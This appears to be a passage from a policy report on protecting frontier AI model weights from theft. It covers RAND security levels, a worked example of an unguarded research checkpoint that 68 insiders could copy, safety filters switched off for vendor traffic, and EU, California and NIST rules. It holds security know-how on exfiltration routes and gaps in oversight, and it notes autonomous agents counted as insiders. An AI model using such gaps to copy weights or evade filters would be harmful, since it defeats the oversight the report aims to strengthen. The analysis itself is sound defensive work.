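Four copies and nine categories give 36 combinations, but many can share a test. For example, if two copies are in the same building, the reviewer can test its doors once. The separate search in the second step matters because the reviewer won't test a copy that isn't on the list.

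One could object that the last step is too harsh. Every large company has some security gap, so a strict reviewer could rate them all SL1, and the ratings would no longer distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Staff might also hide copies if admitting to one could ruin the developer's rating.

Under RAND's definitions, a system at SL3 only has to be "likely" to stop an OC3 attacker, so a gap that the attacker has a 5% chance of finding and using needn't lower the rating. But the reviewer also has to consider the small gaps together. Five independent routes that each give the attacker a 10% chance would together give about a 41% chance, and a defence that fails that often barely counts as likely to succeed. The weakest route therefore limits the developer's rating, and several moderately weak ones can lower it further.

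To encourage honesty, the reviewer can report how long each gap would take to close. A developer that could reach SL3 by deleting one file deserves a different response from one that would need a new building, even if both are at SL2 today.

### A developer with one unguarded copy

A hypothetical developer has 249 of RAND's 262 controls for SL3, or 95%. It keeps its weights in a central store and on the servers that handle customer requests, and it protects both well. Nine months ago, a team studying the model's inner workings found that its debugging software didn't work through the restricted interface, so the team put a compressed 500-gigabyte checkpoint on a shared research cluster and forgot to tell the security staff.

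The reviewer finds the checkpoint by comparing storage bills with the official list. Sixty researchers and eight administrators can read the checkpoint without anyone's approval. The cluster meets SL2 because it has hardware keys and up-to-date software, but its connection allows transfers at one gigabit per second.

The table gives the strongest attacker that each copy would likely stop:

| Category of attack | Central store | Customer servers | Research copy |
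|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | OC3 | OC3 | OC2 |
| Stolen credentials | OC3 | OC3 | OC2 |
| Undermined access control | OC3 | OC3 | OC2 |
| Bypassed security system | OC3 | OC3 | OC2 |
| Attacks specific to AI | OC3 | OC3 | OC3 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | OC3 | OC3 | OC3 |
| Physical access | OC4 | OC3 | OC3 |
| Supply chain | OC3 | OC3 | OC2 |
| Human intelligence | OC3 | OC3 | OC2 |

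The rating should be SL2 because 68 insiders can already open the weak copy, and any of them could send it out in about 67 minutes. The 27 results average 2.8, which a generous assessor might describe as just below SL3. The December ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic are ambiguous in the same way, because "just below" could mean that a company lacks a few minor controls everywhere or that it has one route through which somebody could take everything.

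To confirm the finding, the reviewer gives outside testers a researcher's account and puts a dummy file as large as the checkpoint next to it. The testers take the file on a Tuesday afternoon, and the security team notices on Wednesday morning.

The developer could delete the checkpoint the same day, but that alone shouldn't earn it an SL3 rating. The team made its copy because the approved tools didn't work, so other teams may have done the same. The developer needs to search again for copies, repair the interface so that researchers have no reason to bypass it, and then repeat the test.

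Deleting the copy also doesn't show that nobody stole it earlier. If the cluster keeps its logs for only 90 days, the developer has no record of the first six months. The developer may reach SL3 when a rival already has the model. The reviewer should report separately on how strong the current defences are and whether an earlier theft can be ruled out.

The written result could read: "On 1 December the developer met SL2 for this model. It did not meet SL3, because 68 people could copy a research checkpoint without approval. We can't rule out a theft between March and August." This is much more useful to an investor than a score of 2.8, because it identifies the weakness and the period when a theft could have happened.

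### Insiders outside the scope

A developer can improve its rating by narrowing its definition of an attacker. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. An assessment that excludes these insiders doesn't cover the people with the easiest route to the weights.

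The definition also doesn't make clear how many people it leaves out. A narrow reading leaves out only those who may copy the weights or work on them without close logging, while a broad one also leaves out cloud company technicians who maintain the machines, possibly hundreds of people in all. Readers of the policy have publicly disagreed about which reading is right.

Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks, described earlier, may justify a lower requirement, but a system that insiders can defeat still doesn't meet SL3. The reviewer should ask for a count of the excluded people by job and employer. If the developer can't produce one, it probably doesn't know who can access the weights.

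### Developers that assess themselves

A developer knows its systems better than an outside assessor does, and Anthropic's report contains details that an assessor might have needed months to find. But the developer benefits from a good result, and it can't report a failure it hasn't noticed. In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons as "very low". In August it raised the February rating to "low" after discovering that contractors had been using its models without the filters, which the rating had assumed covered all traffic.

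The August report includes a review by Claude, and Mowshowitz notes that the review raised at least one substantive concern. An AI reviewer can catch contradictions in a long document, but it can't inspect a data centre in person or detect a false statement about a system it has no way to examine. Claude was also developed by the company under review.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. To check weight security, they would need permission to search for copies of the weights and try to steal them, as well as to read documents and interview staff. The developer shouldn't be able to choose which copies the evaluators test or to remove findings from their report. It could reasonably ask them to withhold technical details of a weakness until it has fixed it.

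### Controls that exist only on paper

Anthropic did have the biological filters, and an auditor who tried a dangerous request through the public service would probably have seen them block it. But the vendors' traffic carried a setting, meant for internal use, that switched the filters off, and about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models without the filters. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught, so nobody could have found the problem by reading that log.

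Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse, but the failure lasted about eleven months. If the company had sent a harmless test request through the vendors' route every month, it would have found the fault within about a month.

Another control failed for even longer. Anthropic had filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data. Mowshowitz quotes the company's admission that the filters were misconfigured and did not remove the transcripts for several generations of models.

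Controls on weights can fail in the same way, for example if an egress limit covers the main connection but not the one that engineers use for maintenance. For each control, the reviewer should therefore ask an ordinary employee to try the forbidden action on every route to the weights. The reviewer should check that the system stops and logs each attempt, and that someone on the security team calls the employee to ask about it.

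## What laws and official standards require

The EU and California require developers of the most capable models to describe how they protect their weights, but let each developer decide how strong the protection should be. Neither requires a particular level on RAND's scale.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers named | Non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors" | "Internal or external parties" |
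| Who chooses the level | The developer | The developer |
| Who checks | The EU's AI Office, which receives a report on each model | The state's Attorney General enforces the law; nobody has to inspect the defences |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million |

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in Europe to protect them adequately against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

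The Act itself is binding, and its rules have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. The fines in the table come from Article 101.

A company that signs the code must write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop, given its models' current and expected capabilities. The goal must cover insiders, but the code doesn't specify their skill level, so a developer that excludes sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic does, might argue that it complies. The code doesn't list states by name and covers them only as "other expected" attackers, but a frontier developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect them.

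According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the required measures include keeping a register of every device and location that holds the model weights, preventing the weights from being copied to unmanaged devices, and inspecting data centres for unauthorised people and equipment. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change.

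Before it sells a model, the developer sends the AI Office a report that includes the Security Goal, the measures, and an explanation of how the measures meet the goal. The explanation should cover how closely the measures follow guidance such as RAND's study of weight security. The report also includes any available independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. The developer can't redact the report unless national security law requires it, so the AI Office should learn far more than the public did from Anthropic's August risk report. The developer generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models on the market.

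A developer must protect a model throughout its life, but doesn't have to report on it until putting it on the market, even if the model is already in use internally. If a developer finishes a model in January, uses it for research and starts selling it in November, the AI Office may not get the full report until November. Reports on the developer's earlier models must outline its plans for the next six months, which gives the office some warning.

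The code also exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model. Open models are about four months behind closed ones, so many closed models could lose the code's protection within a year of release. But the exemption doesn't specify which capabilities count, so a developer might claim it for a model that is still better than any open one at finding software flaws.

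### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, these developers must publish a framework that includes how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law therefore covers some sabotage as well as theft, unlike RAND's scale.

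"Unreleased" weights could mean all weights the developer hasn't published, including those of a closed model already on sale, or only the weights of models that aren't yet available in any form. The first reading protects more weights, so a developer that follows it will comply under either.

A developer also has to comply with its own framework, and it may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. The Attorney General can therefore enforce promises that used to be voluntary, but developers also have a reason to make vague ones. If a developer promises to cap outgoing data at ten megabits per second, exceeding the cap violates its framework, but a violation is much harder to prove if it promised only "appropriate controls". The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

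California's rules on reporting incidents wouldn't cover the most likely kind of theft by a state. Developers have to report unauthorised access to weights, or theft of them, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". They have 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model and used it for research, the theft alone wouldn't require a report. The state's annual summary of incidents, due from January 2027, could therefore show no thefts of weights even if several had happened.

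The Attorney General enforces the law's civil penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025), or at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer subject to the main duties. A developer deciding whether to pay for a hundred security staff is more likely to worry about customers and lawsuits than the fine.

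New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed required reasonable cybersecurity protections and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). A duty to have "reasonable" protections is stronger than a duty to publish a description of them, because a court can find that a developer's protections fell short. It is still much less precise than a requirement that names the attacker a developer must withstand. The final text may differ from the bill the legislature passed, so developers should work from the final text.

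Illinois' SB 315 introduces audits from 2028. Audits are most useful when they apply a fixed standard, because a developer with weak promises can pass an audit that only compares its practice with its own framework. The Illinois audits will also start too late to influence much of the preparation for January 2029.

### What existing standards miss

Another problem with a law requiring "industry-standard security" would be that the usual standards weren't written for AI training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) compared several of them, including NIST's general catalogue and the widely used ISO 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It found six gaps.

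*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the draft NIST published in July, addresses some of the gaps but leaves others for later work.

| Gap in existing standards | Why it matters | NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic inside the data centre | Chips exchange huge amounts of data with each other, out of reach of inspection at the perimeter | Recommends monitoring communication between programs |
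| Management systems | An attacker who controls them can spread across the whole cluster | Describes attacks on the small processors that administrators use to control servers remotely |
| Hardware, firmware and suppliers | Buyers have few vendors and little bargaining power | Describes the threats and recommends hardware that verifies software before it runs; leaves the wider supply chain to related work |
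| Checkpoints | Each one is a portable copy of the model | Treats them mainly as a way to recover from failures |
| Detection and response | Ordinary monitoring may not keep up, and stopping a training run is expensive | Asks for more monitoring but concedes that the scale makes it very hard |
| Physical security and stray signals | States can exploit both | Leaves the building and perimeter to related work |

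The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adapting existing standards instead of writing new ones. RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 draft both adapt NIST's catalogue. In the meantime, the foundation advises developers to restrict access to checkpoint storage as tightly as access to their most privileged systems, and to prepare response plans for stolen weights and poisoned checkpoints.

### NIST's draft and the standard to follow

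The NIST draft is a joint project with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main contact for AI companies on testing and standards. It responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The comment period ran from 27 July to 25 September 2026.

Guo and Tomlinson divide a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. They emphasise the access zone, where customer requests and data transfers come in. The operator should log the requests and the model's answers, and a high-security site can limit how fast data enters and leaves. People should approve critical actions, such as putting a model into service. The draft also counts autonomous AI agents as insiders.

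A developer can't use the draft as a pass-or-fail test because it doesn't rank attackers, set security levels or give a figure for the limit on outgoing data. It also covers only the computing environment. Separate work covers the building, power and cooling equipment, supply chain and staff. Guo and Tomlinson present the draft as groundwork for future guidelines, which they expect to form part of a framework for the whole data centre.

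That framework is still under development. The agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by Tomlinson of CAISI called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework". RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 Task Force's draft were in the same session. CAISI could draw on these two detailed sets of controls, but the agenda doesn't show whether CAISI will adopt either.

Private companies can ignore NIST's guidance unless a law or contract requires it, and contracts often do. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that federal contractors must already follow NIST's general catalogue under procurement rules. Those rules could also require the data-centre guidelines once NIST finishes them. The precedent is real, though Wiley Rein has an interest in stressing it because the firm helps companies submit comments to NIST.

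The alert also notes that the draft calls security a shared responsibility of data-centre operators, model owners and users, but directs more of its measures at operators. If a developer rents its computers and the contract doesn't say who limits outgoing data or who checks the firmware, the developer and the operator may each assume that the other is doing it.

### The White House accord and Khanna's letters

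On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

An external audit could be a real improvement if it covers the weights and the auditor can test the defences. Otherwise, a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor who only reads its policies.

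In the same month, Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to five AI companies about the theft of model weights. Such letters put questions on the public record, but an individual member can't force a company to answer. That usually takes a committee with subpoena power. Anthropic, for example, gave incomplete answers to Representative Casar's questions about its test runs.

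### Lessons from other dangerous industries

Other industries have decades of experience with compulsory security. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined American rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, the electricity grid, payment cards and government contractors. It also included interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

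They concluded that a system of rules needs four elements, and that weakness in any one of them leads to more gaps in security.

| Element | A failure elsewhere | AI security when the study appeared |
|---|---|---|
| A leading body with staff, expertise and legal power | Health investigators fell by 30% from 2010 to 2023 while complaints and breaches rose | Several agencies could lead, with more staff and money |
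| Clear security requirements | Cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites went more than ten years without a review | Underdeveloped; companies drew on a patchwork of standards |
| Independent verification | Some payment companies received certificates despite serious flaws that scanners had missed | Voluntary audits and tests |
| Enforcement | Some electricity companies ignored standards that were voluntary | No authority to compel companies |

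Standards and enforcement have improved since then. RAND's 262 controls supply much of the missing detail for SL3, the European Commission can now enforce the AI Act, and California can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework. Independent verification is still the clearest gap, because neither the EU code nor SB 53 provides for an inspector to test a developer's security by trying to steal a dummy file.

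Self-assessment has a poor record, which is a good reason to close that gap. American health regulators at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When they began auditing a sample, they found widespread failures, including organisations without basic safeguards for electronic records. The Department of Defense let its contractors assess their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication, the second proof of identity that RAND expects even at SL1. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win a contract.

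AI should be easier to inspect than health care because there are far fewer organisations to cover. At one point the health regulator had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. With the same number, an AI regulator could assign ten to each of six frontier developers. However, it would be hard to find inspectors who understand both AI systems and state espionage.

Nuclear regulation has the strongest penalty, since a plant can't operate without a licence, which the regulator can revoke. Such powers can be lost, as happened when Congress let the legal authority for the chemical rules expire in 2023. The government has been unable to enforce those rules since.

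Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security results to say which of these systems protects companies best. They also spoke to few current employees of AI developers. The evidence is therefore better on what makes rules fail than on what makes them succeed.

### Whether to write security levels into law

The main argument for a binding security level is that a careful developer currently pays for security that its competitors can skip. A rule covering all developers would remove the reason Anthropic and Google give for not committing to SL4 on their own. It would also protect people outside the companies, who bear much of the harm from a theft.

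The main argument against listing specific controls in law is that the right measures are still changing, along with attackers' tools, so companies could have to keep spending on outdated controls. Staff may also treat a fixed list as a box-ticking exercise and stop looking for weaknesses it doesn't cover. Strict rules could favour large developers over small ones, or slow American companies but not their foreign rivals.

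These objections are stronger against a law that specifies controls than against one that specifies the result. Congress could require developers to stop a named category of attacker and let an agency update the list of controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law that gives agencies this kind of authority. The group criticises SB 53 because the state can only recommend updates to the law's definitions each year.

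Mitch and colleagues sketch a similar system. Developers of the riskiest models would have to follow a basic set of controls at about SL3, plus broader requirements at SL3 and SL4 that they could meet in their own way. They would have to report serious incidents, including data theft, within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. Government teams would test their systems by attacking them, and inspectors would visit.

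The proposed fines are also large enough to affect a big company. The worst violations could cost a developer $10 million, plus $5 million a day until it fixed them, up to perhaps 2% of its annual revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would reach the $400 million limit after 78 days.

This flexibility makes compliance harder to judge. Inspectors can easily check whether a fence exists, but they can disagree about whether a developer's security would stop a state attacker. The agency would need to define an acceptable failure rate and employ people able to judge the evidence. The sketch also sorts models by the computing power used to train them, with the top tier starting at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California. A smaller model distilled from a larger one could fall below that threshold and still be dangerous, so the tiers should also take account of what a model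 can do.

SL3 is the most realistic level to make binding first, because developers can reach it without new chips or buildings. RAND's list of controls is still new, so the agency should be able to correct it quickly. For SL4 and SL5, a law could require developers to prepare the measures that take a long time and report their progress, without mandating designs that engineers are still testing.

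Legislation is also slow. If work on a law began in December 2026, and Congress took a year to pass it, an agency took another to write the rules, and developers had a third to comply, SL3 would not become binding until December 2029. Government buyers could act sooner by writing the controls into their contracts, though this would apply only to developers that want government business. Investors and insurers can also require the controls without a new law.
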